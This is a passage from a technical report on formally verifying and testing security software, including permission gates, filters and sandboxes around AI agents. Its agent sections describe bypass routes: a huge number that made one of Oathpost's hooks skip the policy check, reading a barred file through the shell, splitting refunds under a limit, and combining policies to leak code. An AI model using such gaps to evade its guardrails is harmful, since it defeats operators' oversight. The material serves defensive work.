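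### Types of failure, and Amazon's practice

Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises the five types of boundary failure in Kobeissi's paper:

- Instructions for a particular processor behave differently from the model in the proof.
- Code that calls the proved functions leaves out a required check or mishandles an error.
- The specification is consistent but lacks a rule that users need, such as a single valid form for each signature.
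- Code that joins proved parts together has a simple mistake, such as the wrong variable or the wrong order of steps.
- The specification or the proof is wrong, often because the build never ran the proof checker on it.

Comparing the software with a model helps with the first, second and fourth types if the test runs the complete program on the processors that customers use. It helps with the third only if the model's author knew the missing rule. For the last type, the tester has to run the specification itself and compare the results with something independent.

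Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified libcrypto, but says Amazon manages them differently. Amazon's description of its proof repository, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *awslabs/aws-lc-verification*, claims proofs only for "portions of AWS libcrypto". Amazon aims for full correctness proofs of the most common algorithms, parameter sets and key lengths (AWS, 2024). Its engineers can't add a change until all the proofs pass, which takes about half an hour, according to slides from AWS (2024). In 2023, only about 16 of 616 changes involved fixes to the proofs. Amazon also uses different tools for C and assembly code, and Kostic (2026) explains how its proofs connect where the two meet.

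Cryspen's default build skipped proofs that were slow to check. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* reports, citing Kobeissi's paper, that only 58.4 per cent of the deployed ML-KEM code had its proofs checked.

### The developers' reply

Bhargavan (2026) responded for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, a week after Kobeissi's first findings. Bhargavan writes that verified libraries can still have bugs, but that over a decade these have repeatedly turned up in unverified parts, such as wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified parts have stayed free of them. Proofs therefore let reviewers concentrate on the unverified code. libcrux is a young, pre-release library whose guarantees cover only its verified modules, and its repository documents which modules those are. Bhargavan took personal responsibility for the SHA-3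 bug and said that Cryspen was making its documentation more precise and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far.

Symbolic Software responded by citing the two wrong ML-KEM specifications and the false statement about 12-bit numbers. Whether these are bugs in verified code depends partly on definitions. Bhargavan's article mentions two earlier specification errors in HACL\*, an older library, as examples of a known kind of problem. None of the four mistakes makes libcrux produce a wrong answer. Kobeissi counts them as bugs because the claim of correctness rests on the specifications and proofs.

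The two sides also disagree about facts. Bhargavan says that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen merges any change. Symbolic Software points to a status file that lists a module as fully verified, a header in that module that describes it as less than fully verified, and a default setting that skips its proofs. It found no automated job that had ever turned on the full check. The evidence favours Symbolic Software, because a working proof checker would have rejected the statement that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit.

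They also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and then merged them under the chief executive's name. Cryspen's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), a security advisory, credits Kobeissi as the first to report two of the bugs. Flyingpenguin quotes Bhargavan as later telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

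Kobeissi then examined hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code for the proof checker. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* acknowledges that hax gives real guarantees for simple arithmetic and loops of known length, but demonstrates gaps with small programs written for the purpose. The cipher ChaCha20 rotates its numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits. The proof library doesn't define what a rotation does, so a version that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 bits would pass the same checks, though standard test vectors would expose the error immediately.

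In another demonstration, a program prepares an Ed25519 secret key incorrectly, but a false assumption in the code lets the proof succeed anyway. A test that signs a message and checks the signature also passes, because both steps use the same wrong key. Comparing the public key with one from an independent program would reveal the mistake.

### What a clear statement of scope contains

A buyer learns little from the word "verified" on a product until the seller explains which code has proofs and what they establish. AI is making such labels easier to obtain. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that wrote the proofs for production cryptographic code in 11.4 hours, for $466.99. Its developers state that the proofs cover the portable version of the code but not the versions that use special processor instructions. They also check automatically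 that the AI system has not removed anything it was supposed to prove.

A useful statement of scope answers these questions:

- Which modules have proofs, and in which version of the product?
- What property do the proofs establish, and where does the specification come from?
- Which processors and compiler settings do they cover?
- Does the proof checker run on every change, and what does it accept without proof?
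- What do the proofs take on trust, and how does the team test it?

mlkem-native, an ML-KEM library that Amazon uses, has a document on the scope, assumptions and risks of its proofs and invites readers to report risks it has missed. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* gives fixed meanings to four words, so that "proven", "checked", "tested" and "trusted" never stand for one another. A million random multiplications, for instance, count as tested and not as proven.

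A buyer with access to the code can check a claim that software is formally verified without being able to write proofs. Red Sky Alliance describes Kobeissi's method, which needs only a text editor and command-line tools. The auditor searches the code and build files for anything that excludes a module from checking, compares the constants and steps in the specification with the published standard, and confirms that the proof checker runs. The auditor then compares the results with the product's documentation.

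For the example permission gate, an honest statement might read: "In version 4.2, `decide` returns DENY whenever a forbid rule matches, and Lean rechecks the proof on every change. We have no proofs about the code that reads rules and paths, but each night we compare it with the model on 10^8 requests, including paths that contain `..`, on the same processors our customers use. Neither the proof nor the tests cover the code that sends requests to the gate."

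## Permission checks and content filters around AI agents

Developers put two kinds of guardrail between an AI agent and the things it can affect. A permission gate applies exact rules to typed actions (requests with a fixed form, such as reading a named file or refunding a stated amount), so a short formal model can compute the right answer for each request. A learned content filter is a neural network that reads text and estimates whether it is harmful. Nobody has a formal specification of "harmful", so a tester can only measure how often the filter agrees with people's judgements.

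### What a tester can check about a learned filter

If a filter blocks all 3,000 harmful requests in a test set, the 3/N rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of that kind. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it gets through. It also depends on people's judgment of which requests were harmful.

A language model can also replace a permission gate. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a model checks each tool call that would change something. It reads the policy, the conversation and the proposed call, marks each requirement as met or not met, and returns PASS or BLOCK. The guard comes from the same company and size class as the agent's own model, so that any improvement must come from the method rather than a stronger model. That makes sense in an experiment, but in real use, text that misleads the agent might well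 mislead a similar guard too.

The code around a learned filter is ordinary software, and it can have a model:

```
guard(text):
    score = filter(text)
    if the filter timed out, or score is not a number: BLOCK
    if score >= 0.8: BLOCK
    otherwise: ALLOW
```

A tester can compare the production code with this model by replacing the neural network with a stand-in that returns any score the tester chooses. The stand-in should sometimes return exactly 0.8, sometimes nothing, and sometimes NaN, the value computers use for the result of an invalid calculation such as 0 divided by 0. In most programming languages, `NaN >= 0.8` is false, so production code that checks only the threshold would allow the text. A filter might return NaN once in many millions of requests, so an accuracy test on 3,000 examples would almost certainly miss this bug. The same method works for code that splits long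 texts into pieces or chooses a filter for each language.

Some exact rules depend on learned detectors. A company might let an agent email a document to outsiders only if two detectors find no personal data in it. Suppose each detector misses personal data in 1 per cent of the documents that contain it. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss it in 1 of these documents in 10,000. If they miss it in the same documents, both could miss it in as many as 1 in 100. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute upper limits on the chance of failure for more complicated rules without assuming independence. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a good reason to avoid that assumption. The limits still depend on each detector's miss rate, which someone has to measure on documents like the ones the agent will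 send.

### Cedar rules for agents' tool calls

According to *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, the team at Amazon that proved its authorization engine correct is now applying the same techniques to AI agents. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, has a feature called Policy that applies Cedar rules to their tool calls. The agent reaches its tools through a gateway that runs outside the agent's own code. The gateway turns each call into a Cedar request, with the tool as the action and the tool's arguments as part of the context, and forwards the call only if Cedar allows it. A simplified rule for a customer service agent might be:

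```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

A customer who tricks the agent into requesting a refund of 5,000 will not get it, because no language model takes part in the decision. However, the rule limits each refund and not the total, so the agent could make a hundred refunds of 499. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so the application would have to supply a running total. The nightly comparison of Cedar with its Lean model covers the decision but not the gateway's translation of tool calls into Cedar requests. A mistake in similar code caused the bug in Cedar's add-on for Express.

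NVIDIA's *OpenShell* is open-source software that runs agents in sandboxes. A supervisor outside each sandbox checks the agent's network requests against a policy, and can allow a read while blocking a write through the same interface. The supervisor keeps passwords and access keys out of the sandbox and adds them only to requests that have passed its checks. OpenShell is adopting Cedar for its policies. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives three reasons: an algorithm can always determine how two policies compare, Cedar is an open industry standard, and it could be extended to support rules about the order of events.

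Agents that work for a long time often need new permissions, and Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, argues that reviewing such requests breaks down at the scale of agents. OpenShell's policy prover is meant to help. It answers questions such as whether data can leave the sandbox, and whether the agent can write somewhere that it should only read. For a proposed change, it looks for an action *a* such that

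*proposed(a) is true and boundary(a) is false*

where *boundary* describes the most that the operator is willing to allow. Like Cedar's symbolic compiler, the prover gives this formula to an SMT solver. The reviewer gets either a proof that the new policy stays within the boundary or a concrete action that exceeds it. Suppose one rule lets an agent only read from a code-hosting site, and another lets the program `git` connect to the same site without inspection. Each looks harmless, but together they let the agent publish the company's code.

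Google has built a similar tool for policies written in its Common Expression Language. In an example from Google Open Source Blog's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), an AI agent tidies up a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production only. If the agent drops a pair of brackets, the new rule could open port 443 everywhere, and a check that the two versions are equivalent would fail.

Provers like these work on a description of the policy. If OpenShell's supervisor treats a request differently from the prover's formulas, the proof does not establish what will happen to that request. Comparing the supervisor with the formulas on random requests could reveal such differences, as Amazon's daily tests do for its symbolic compiler.

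### A governance kernel and its Rocq specification

Mashin is a system for running workflows that use language models. To act, a workflow must issue one of 14 kinds of directive, such as a web request or a shell command, and a kernel decides whether the workflow's trust level and capabilities permit it. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) specifies these decisions in Rocq, as part of a development with 454 theorems.

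To connect the theorems to the running system, McCann rewrote the specification as a 148-line reference program and compared its output with the system's on random inputs. On the 188th input, the specification allowed a shell command that the running system refused. One part of the system called the necessary capability `compute.exec`, while another part accepted only `compute.code.execute`. Unit tests had missed this because each part worked correctly by itself. The bug made the system too strict, so a test that checked only whether the system allowed forbidden actions would have missed it too.

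After fixing the bug, McCann tested seven properties on 10,000 random inputs each and found no disagreements. This is the source of the paper's figure of more than 70,000. But only one of the seven properties compares decisions to allow or deny, so the 3/N limit for those decisions is about 3 in 10,000, not 3 in 70,000. Random testing may not have been necessary, because a computer could check every possible decision in moments. In the specification, a decision depends on one of 14 directives, a trust level and a subset of eight capabilities, which gives 14 × 2^8 = 3,584 cases for each trust level.

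McCann contradicts himself about what the tests covered. He says in his method description that they compared the reference program with the running system, but in his list of limitations he says they did not test the running system directly. The `compute.exec` bug was in the running system's own list of capabilities, so the tests must have covered at least that list.

The main safety theorem is also weaker than it sounds. It proves that every workflow run through the kernel satisfies a predicate called `gov_safe`, which permits input and output only while a flag is true. By the paper's definition, any check sets the flag to true, whatever its result, and nothing sets it back to false. A kernel that made one check, ignored the refusal and then did whatever the workflow asked would satisfy `gov_safe`. Mashin's kernel does stop after a refusal, but the assurance of this comes from a separate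 theorem, which proves that a denied directive causes no input or output.

McCann also describes seL4 incorrectly, writing that its developers tested a Haskell specification against the C code, and that agreement on 70,000 inputs meets "the same evidentiary standard". The seL4 team's published claims rest on its refinement proof, which covers every input. Elsewhere in the paper, McCann calls the testing an intermediate step towards full verification. Such a proof costs much more than testing, and the trading firm Jane Street cites seL4 as an example of how much formal methods can cost.

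### An agent framework proved in Dafny

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of PocketFlow, a small framework that carries out an agent's steps. The framework accepts only four kinds of action. It must read files only inside a workspace folder, call only tools on a list, and stop after a fixed number of steps. The Dafny verifier checks that it follows these rules for every possible sequence of actions. The proof allows the AI to return any action at all, so it makes no assumptions about the AI's goals or abilities.

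The proof has the same form as seL4's refinement proof, except that matching steps must also have matching external effects. If the specification's effects are always within the policy, so are the implementation's.

Claude models wrote the specification and the proofs. To stop them from simply describing what the code does, Moon and Varshney put up an information barrier. The step that writes the safety property sees the interface and a template, but not the code. Each specification then has to pass three tests:

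- Dafny must be able to read it.
- A version of the proof with its central argument removed must fail.
- A version with a deliberate mistake must fail.

Moon and Varshney ran the process on two workflows, with and without the barrier. Every specification passed all three tests, but one was worthless. The second workflow searches documents to answer questions, and the template had no field for that activity. With the barrier, the AI system used another field as a stand-in and proved something meaningful. Without it, the system detected that the template didn't fit and left the field empty. The safety property then covered no events, so it was true whatever the workflow did. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each part of the property applies to something that can happen. Running the specification on a forbidden search would also have revealed the problem, because the specification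 would have accepted the search.

Dafny's compiler turns the proved program into Python, but nobody has proved the compiler correct. Moon and Varshney ran the Python on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. Comparing the Python version with the original PocketFlow on the same actions would instead test whether the proved version still does everything the framework's users expect.

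### Turning language into logic

Most companies write their policies in English, so someone has to translate them into formal rules before a gate can apply them. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses one language model to write Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and policy documents, and another to criticise them. On a medical benchmark, the rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. A tool can prove that such rules are consistent with one another, but not that they match the meaning of the English. With this approach, a person can at least review the rules once, before the agent starts work.

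Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of Bedrock Guardrails, compare a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. The company first turns a policy document into logical rules. Each time the chatbot answers a question, language models must translate the question and answer into values for the variables in those rules, so that a solver can determine whether the answer follows from the rules.

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase:

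*return_allowed if and only if days_since_purchase ≤ 30*

A customer writes that a lamp arrived four weeks ago, and the chatbot replies that the customer can return it. If the translation sets *days_since_purchase* to 28, the solver classifies the reply as valid, which is correct for that value. But if delivery took a week, the customer bought the lamp 35 days ago, so the reply is wrong and passed the check because of an error in the translation.

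Amazon's checks produce several translations and report an ambiguity if they disagree too much. Like other differential testing, this can miss an error that all the translations share. If every translation confuses the delivery date with the purchase date, for example, the checks report no ambiguity. That mistake is more likely here because there is no `days_since_delivery` variable. A company can reduce the risk by testing the translation on sentences whose correct values a person has worked out.

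### The argument for the example gate

The company in the running example wants to know that its agent never reads a file it shouldn't. Showing this takes five steps, and differential testing supports only some of them.

| Step | What has to be true | Does differential testing support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proved rules | The model denies every request that a forbid rule matches | No, the proof establishes this |
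| Agreement with the code | The gate makes the same decision as the model | Yes, directly |
| Correct parsing | The request that the gate checks names the file that the system opens | Yes, if tests start from raw requests and record which file opens |
| Complete mediation | No file access avoids the gate | Partly: it can find a way round but not rule one out |
| The right policy | The rules forbid everything the company wants to forbid | No |

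If the agent reads a file it shouldn't, then either the access avoided the gate, the gate checked the wrong request, the gate disagreed with the model, or the rules permitted it. So

*Pr(wrong file) ≤ Pr(bypass) + Pr(misread request) + Pr(P ≠ M) + Pr(rules permit it)*

Comparing the gate's decisions with those of the model puts a limit on only the third term. If the rules wrongly permit access to a file in 1 of every 100,000 requests, an afternoon spent reading the rules might make the agent much safer, while another year of nightly comparisons would hardly help.

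Shaw (2026) studies parsing and mediation in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*. Shaw built Oathpost, which can check an agent's tool calls inside the agent's code, in a gateway in front of its tools, in a web proxy, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. All four use the same decision service. Shaw sent 180 hand-written cases and 1,360 generated ones through them and compared the results from the other three with those from the check inside the agent's code. The decision, the reasons and the audit record matched in all 1,865 comparisons where a decision came back.

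In five generated cases, the hook never sent a request for a decision. The policy limited a search to 100 results, and the searches in these cases specified enormous limits, such as 2^53 or 10^30. Before sending a request, the hook measured its size by writing it in a standard format that doesn't allow whole numbers that large. The hook handled the resulting error as if the whole request were too long. In its strict setting, it refused the call without recording a decision. In the default setting, it gave no verdict, added one to a count of gaps in the evidence, and deferred to the coding agent's own permission settings. An agent could therefore avoid Oathpost's check on any call by adding one huge number to it.

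A comparison that began at the decision service would have missed this, as with Cedar's add-on for Express. None of the hand-written cases contained such a number. Shaw's generator deliberately included values that programs are known to handle differently, which is probably a better way to test parsing than drawing requests at random.

Shaw also planted faults to see what the tests would catch. One fault removed the arguments from a request on its way to the decision service. In 97 of 217 cases the decision stayed the same, so only comparing the request itself revealed the loss. Tests of the example gate should therefore compare the parsed path as well as the final ALLOW or DENY. Otherwise a parser could damage paths unnoticed until someone added a rule that depended on the damaged part.

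Oathpost's decision service runs two policy engines and returns no answer if they disagree about which rules fail. Shaw made 343 working versions of the engines and their shared code, each altered from the original. The two engines disagreed on at least one case in 66 per cent of these versions, and 25 per cent passed every test, though some of those changes were harmless. Five changes to the shared code caused the same error in both engines and were detected only because a person had written down an expected answer.

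Agreement can also hide a rule that never applies. If an operator limits which websites an agent may contact, but the gateway doesn't send the decision service the call's destination, the service treats the limit as not applicable and allows the call. Several of Oathpost's checking points do the same, so the comparison shows no error. These results come from one system, which Shaw built and tested with artificial cases, but similar mistakes could occur wherever one program describes an action to another.

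Complete mediation is hardest for agents that can run shell commands. An agent barred from reading `/project/keys/api.txt` through the gate could print the file with `cat`, and a gate that receives only the action "run a command" can't easily detect this. Moon and Varshney warn that if a framework includes a general shell action, its guarantee is only as strong as its control over the shell. *Tether* (2026) combines a verified policy engine with operating-system monitoring of processes, files and network calls. Without such monitoring, the gate depends on a sandbox beneath it to block the other routes.

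The last step, getting the policy right, is often the weakest. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate in Lean and proved that it allows a call only if the policy does. They wrote 45 rules covering the parts of three customer service policies that a gate can enforce. Some rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, the agent must look up an order before changing it. The agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed, because the gate keeps its own record of confirmations.

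They tested the gate with five language models on simulated conversations. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 calls that changed something and broke the rules, and with it they made none. A language model that judged the conversations against the full English policies flagged 9.7 per cent of them without the gate and 5.6 per cent with it. The gate had allowed every call in the conversations that were still flagged. The judge makes mistakes, so the figures are approximate, but they suggest that more than half of the conversations with violations involved something the formal rules didn't cover.

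### What such guarantees are worth

The example gate is a small case of guaranteed safe AI, a more ambitious proposal that David Dalrymple and others set out in a 2024 position paper. As *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarises it, a world model predicts the results of an AI system's output, a safety specification defines which results are acceptable, and a verifier checks each output against both before it takes effect. The world model for a file gate only has to describe folders and paths, while one for a power station would have to describe the machinery.

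Supporters value such guarantees because they don't depend on the AI system's abilities or intentions. A gate that blocks access to a file blocks it for every system. As Moon and Varshney put it, "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it." By contrast, training an AI system to behave well, or monitoring its reasoning for signs of bad intentions, may stop working as the system becomes more capable.

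The theorem holds however capable the AI system is, but this is less true of its assumptions. Moon and Varshney argue that the match between the specification and the running code doesn't weaken as AI systems improve, since the code stays the same. But a more capable system is more likely to find a place where they don't match. An ordinary agent might never ask for 2^53 search results, but one looking for a way past Oathpost could find the bug in the source code. Better AI systems can also help defenders find such bugs first, as Claude did in the Linux kernel's eBPF checker, so progress in AI could make these checks either more or less secure.

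Critics also object that an agent can do harm using only permitted actions. For example, it could save a script with a hidden security hole in a folder it is allowed to write to, and a colleague might run the script a week later. Moon and Varshney accept this limit. Their method covers properties of actions and the arguments passed to them, and they leave truthfulness, deception and manipulation to other methods.

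Permitting less can make an agent safer but much less useful. In another of Sankar and colleagues' experiments, attackers who tried to misuse agents directly succeeded 57.9 per cent of the time without the gate and 5.9 per cent with it. But the gate allowed only reading, and the agents' success at legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. More precise rules keep agents more useful. In the customer service conversations, where the rules allowed changes under stated conditions, success fell only from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent.

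The deeper disagreement is about whether proofs can apply to the physical world. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that they can apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of it. Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, whose verified software would have run correctly even if the landing had failed for some other reason. Critics also doubt that anyone could collect enough data about the starting conditions, or that a guarantee would hold for long.

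The response is that a model, though always imperfect, can be incomplete without being wrong. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. If the specification requires less than 60, that prediction is enough, and exact starting conditions are unnecessary. The guarantee may also be a probability, such as at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler, safer system if they differ. Even a guarantee that covers only a short period is useful if it shows that the safer system could still take over when the period ends.

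These replies are convincing where engineers already know a machine's operating limits. They are less convincing for harms like deception, where nobody knows which quantity to limit. A monitor also helps only if the first sign of trouble comes early enough to act on. Whether the proposal can work for complicated physical systems depends largely on how soon AI systems can help build accurate models of them, and the response acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about this.

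A model of software is much easier to check, because a tester can run the real program millions of times and compare its behavior with the model's. Some of the interest has moved toward software. The newsletter that used to cover guaranteed safe AI announced in *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) that it would focus more explicitly on AI security.

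## Sandboxes, logs and monitors around AI systems

An agent's sandbox has to block the routes around the permission gate. Like seL4, it has to provide integrity and confidentiality, so that code inside it can't change or learn anything outside without permission. It also has to limit memory, processor time and network traffic, or one agent could stop everyone else's work.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) warn in *AI Sandboxes* that isolation is necessary but not sufficient to justify some claims about a sandbox. Even with correct isolation, the security of a container, a common lightweight sandbox, depends on where its software came from, how the host computer is configured and how it stores passwords.

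### The layers of a sandbox

Most sandboxes combine several mechanisms, and some are much easier to test against a model than others.

| Layer | What it controls | Is there a formal model? |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | Which requests a program can make to the operating system | Easy to write for the filter; no complete one for Linux, which carries out the requests |
| WebAssembly runtime | Which memory a program can use and which outside functions it can call | Yes, though testing tools may not support the newest features |
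| Virtual machine | What a whole guest operating system can reach | For some hypervisors, and for parts of others |
| Processor | Which memory each program can reach | Good ones for what instructions compute; fewer for what they reveal through timing |

A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file. A system-call filter is a small permission gate that uses the call's number and arguments to decide whether to allow it, so a tester can compare it with a model, as with the example gate. But once the filter allows a call, isolation depends on how the Linux kernel carries it out. The standard Linux filter also can't read text that an argument points to, such as a file name, so it can forbid opening any file but can't forbid opening one particular file.

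Linux's eBPF checker has to establish that the small programs it lets into the kernel can't touch memory they shouldn't. It does this partly by working out a range of possible values for each number in a program. Let *A* be the range before an instruction, *f(x)* the instruction's true result for the value *x*, and *F(A)* the range that the checker calculates for the result. The checker is right about this instruction if, for every *A* and *x*:

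*If x is in A, then f(x) is in F(A).*

The model, *f*, is ordinary computer arithmetic. Suppose numbers run from 0 to 15 and then wrap round to 0. If a checker ignored wrapping and treated 15 as the maximum, it would calculate that the sum of a number between 10 and 12 and a number between 3 and 5 is between 13 and 15. But 12 + 5 wraps round to 1, which is outside that range. There are 136 possible ranges, and checking every pair of values in every pair of ranges takes only 665,856 additions.

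Nobody can try every 64-bit number, but an SMT solver can search for a counterexample without testing the values one by one. A tool called Agni does this for Linux, using formulas it derives from the kernel's C code. It exposed bugs in older versions and proved the range calculations correct in version 5.19, from 2022. Those calculations are only part of the checker, so the proof is consistent with Claude later finding a hundred or more flaws in the checker.

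### A verified interpreter as the oracle for WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that browsers and servers can run in isolation. Each program gets its own block of memory, and the runtime must stop it if it tries to read or write past the end. The program can call an outside function only if the host supplies that function. Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, translates WebAssembly into machine code for speed, so a mistake in the translation could remove these protections.

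WebAssembly's designers wrote a formal specification of the language on paper. *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* presents a version for the proof assistant Isabelle, with an interpreter proved to follow it. While proving that the language's type system is sound, the researchers found several problems in the official specification. They also compared their interpreter with industrial ones on random programs.

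Wasmtime's developers tried using WebAssembly's official reference interpreter as a test oracle, but gave up because it was too slow. The interpreter had quadratic behaviour, so some programs ten times as long could take a hundred times as long to run. The interpreter's maintainers chose not to speed it up because they wanted its code to follow the text of the specification closely. In *Agenda item 03-17*, Watt (February 2022) proposed replacing it with a faster interpreter whose core came from the Isabelle version.

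Making an interpreter faster tends to make it harder to read, as was also true of Amazon's pattern matching. A later interpreter, WasmRef-Isabelle, is fast and comes with a proof that it agrees with an earlier, simpler interpreter that researchers had already verified. People can therefore read the simple definitions while the tests run the fast code. According to Trela, the proof took a few months as a fourth-year student project.

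| Oracle | Tests completed | Slowest test |
|---|---|---|
| Official reference interpreter | 1,900,091 | 48 seconds |
| WasmRef-Isabelle | 2,740,908 | Under 1 second |
| Wasmi, an unverified interpreter | 2,793,736 | Under 1 second |

In Trela's comparison, the verified interpreter completed only 2 per cent fewer tests than the unverified one. Wasmtime's developers adopted the verified interpreter as an oracle, so tests now compare Wasmtime with an interpreter proved to follow the specification. The proof doesn't cover the step that turns Isabelle definitions into a running program, but a mistake there would probably make the interpreter's results differ from Wasmtime's.

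An oracle can only check programs it can run. Wasmtime's *diff_spec.rs*, which connects Wasmtime to the specification interpreter, limits each generated program to one memory, so a bug that needs two memories cannot appear in these comparisons. When Wasmi is the oracle, *diff_wasmi.rs* turns off threads, exceptions and some other features. Using several oracles helps if they support different features, but the newest features, whose code probably contains many of the bugs, may have no independent oracle.

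This comparison tests one important part of isolation. If a program reads past the end of its memory, the model stops it, so a runtime that lets it continue will produce a different result from the model. But if a mistranslated instruction overwrites some of the host's memory and the program still returns the right answer, comparing answers won't reveal the damage. The tester would have to fill the surrounding memory with known values and check them afterwards.

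### Bounded proofs for virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the agent its own operating system. An agent that takes full control of that system still has to get past the hypervisor, whose interface is usually much smaller than the Linux kernel's.

Amazon's Firecracker engineers use Kani, a tool that checks Rust code, on every change to their virtual machine software. A Kani check looks like a property-based test, except that its inputs stand for all possible values. Kani turns the code and the property into a formula, and a solver searches for values that break the property. If the solver finds none, the property holds for every input up to fixed limits, such as a maximum number of loop iterations.

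For example, suppose a hypervisor must check that a buffer lies inside the guest's memory of 2^30 bytes. The code adds the buffer's starting position to its length and checks that the total is at most 2^30. Both are 64-bit numbers, so a large enough length makes the total wrap round to a small number, and the check passes. If a tester draws valid starting positions and 64-bit lengths uniformly at random, only about one test in 34 billion triggers this bug, so a run of 10^8 tests would have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. A solver would find it easily, because the formula describes exactly how the sum wraps.

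These proofs also suit software that changes often, because each successful run of Kani covers all inputs within its limits for the version it checks. But a proof about requests with up to four buffers does not cover a request with five. The proofs also do not cover the Linux kernel, which Firecracker relies on to run its virtual machines.

Amazon has gone further with the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart in its cloud. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) reports that Amazon used Verus to prove key components of the engine correct.

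Large AI models do most of their computation on graphics processors (GPUs), which customers often share. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* warns that a failure to isolate customers from one another on a shared GPU could be very serious. It introduces Keystone, a recently started project with researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL that aims to build software for running language models with machine-checked guarantees. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds the project.

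### Why isolation is harder to test than a decision

One request and its answer are enough to show a mistake in the example gate. Isolation is harder to test because it requires that certain things never happen, whatever sequence of operations the programs perform. Linux has more than 300 system calls. With 300 calls and one fixed choice of arguments for each, there are 8.1 billion sequences of four calls, which would take just over two hours to test at a million sequences a second. Sequences of six would take 23 years. Real calls have many possible arguments, and a second program running at the same time multiplies the possibilities further.

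Confidentiality causes a further problem because no single run can reveal a violation. If program B receives the number 7, a tester can't tell from this whether B has learned something about program A's secret. The tester has to run everything again with a different secret and see whether B observes anything different. Researchers call the required property noninterference:

*If two starting states differ only in A's secret, then B observes the same thing in both runs.*

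The definition of "observes" has to include timing, which functional models usually leave out. On seL4, one program can learn another's secret through a shared cache, even though the kernel and the model may still return the same results for every call.

### Testing what a processor leaks

Testing for timing leaks requires a formal statement of what a processor may reveal. Correnson, Zeng and Hofmann (2026), in *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs*, describe such a statement, called a hardware-software contract. For each program and input, the contract gives a list, called a trace, of everything that running the program might reveal, such as the memory addresses it uses.

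Let *C(P, s)* be the contract's trace for the program *P* on the input *s*. Let *H(P, s, m)* be what an attacker can observe on the actual processor, where *m* is the starting state of its caches and other hidden parts. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every *P*, *s*, *s′* and *m*:

*If C(P, s) = C(P, s′), then H(P, s, m) = H(P, s′, m).*

Suppose a program reads memory at the address *a*. It also contains an instruction that would use a secret *s* as an address, but the program always skips that instruction. Under the contract, only the addresses used by instructions the program actually executes may leak.

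| Run | *a* | *s* | Contract's trace | Addresses found in the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 and 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 and 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 and 3 |

Runs 1 and 2 have the same trace but leave different addresses in the cache, so the processor violates the contract. Runs 1 and 3 have different traces, so comparing them doesn't show whether the processor violates it. The secret reached the cache because modern processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data those instructions fetched stays in the cache.

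Revizor applies this test to real chips. It generates short random programs and inputs, computes the contract's traces, measures the cache after each run, and looks for inputs with equal traces but different measurements. On Intel processors, Revizor rediscovered several known kinds of leak, including Spectre, the best-known attack that exploits processors' guesses, and found new variants.

The input generator matters as much here as for the example gate. If *a* were a random 64-bit number, two inputs would almost never have the same trace, so nearly every comparison would be useless. A better generator makes the second input by changing only values that don't affect the trace. The two runs should also start from the same hidden state *m*. Testers can't set *m* directly, so they have to repeat measurements to separate real leaks from noise.

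A contract, like any specification, can be too permissive. Every processor satisfies a contract that allows everything to leak, but no programmer can protect a secret under it. One useful compromise assumes that the processor mispredicts every branch, and adds the addresses from the mispredicted paths to the trace. Under this contract, the traces for runs 1 and 2 contain 3 and 5 respectively, so they differ and the processor hasn't violated the contract. The programmer has to make sure that the skipped instruction can't use the secret.

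This division of labour is the main advantage of contracts. Engineers can show that a program's trace doesn't depend on its secrets, and separately test or prove that the processor satisfies the contract. Together, the two results show that the program doesn't leak its secrets on that processor. Correnson and colleagues used the Rocq proof checker to prove that two simple models of processors satisfy standard contracts. An earlier proof on paper, also for a simple processor, took 25 dense pages. For a commercial chip whose design is secret, outsiders have to rely on tests, and a test that measures only the cache won't detect leaks through anything else.

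### A logging test with a crash

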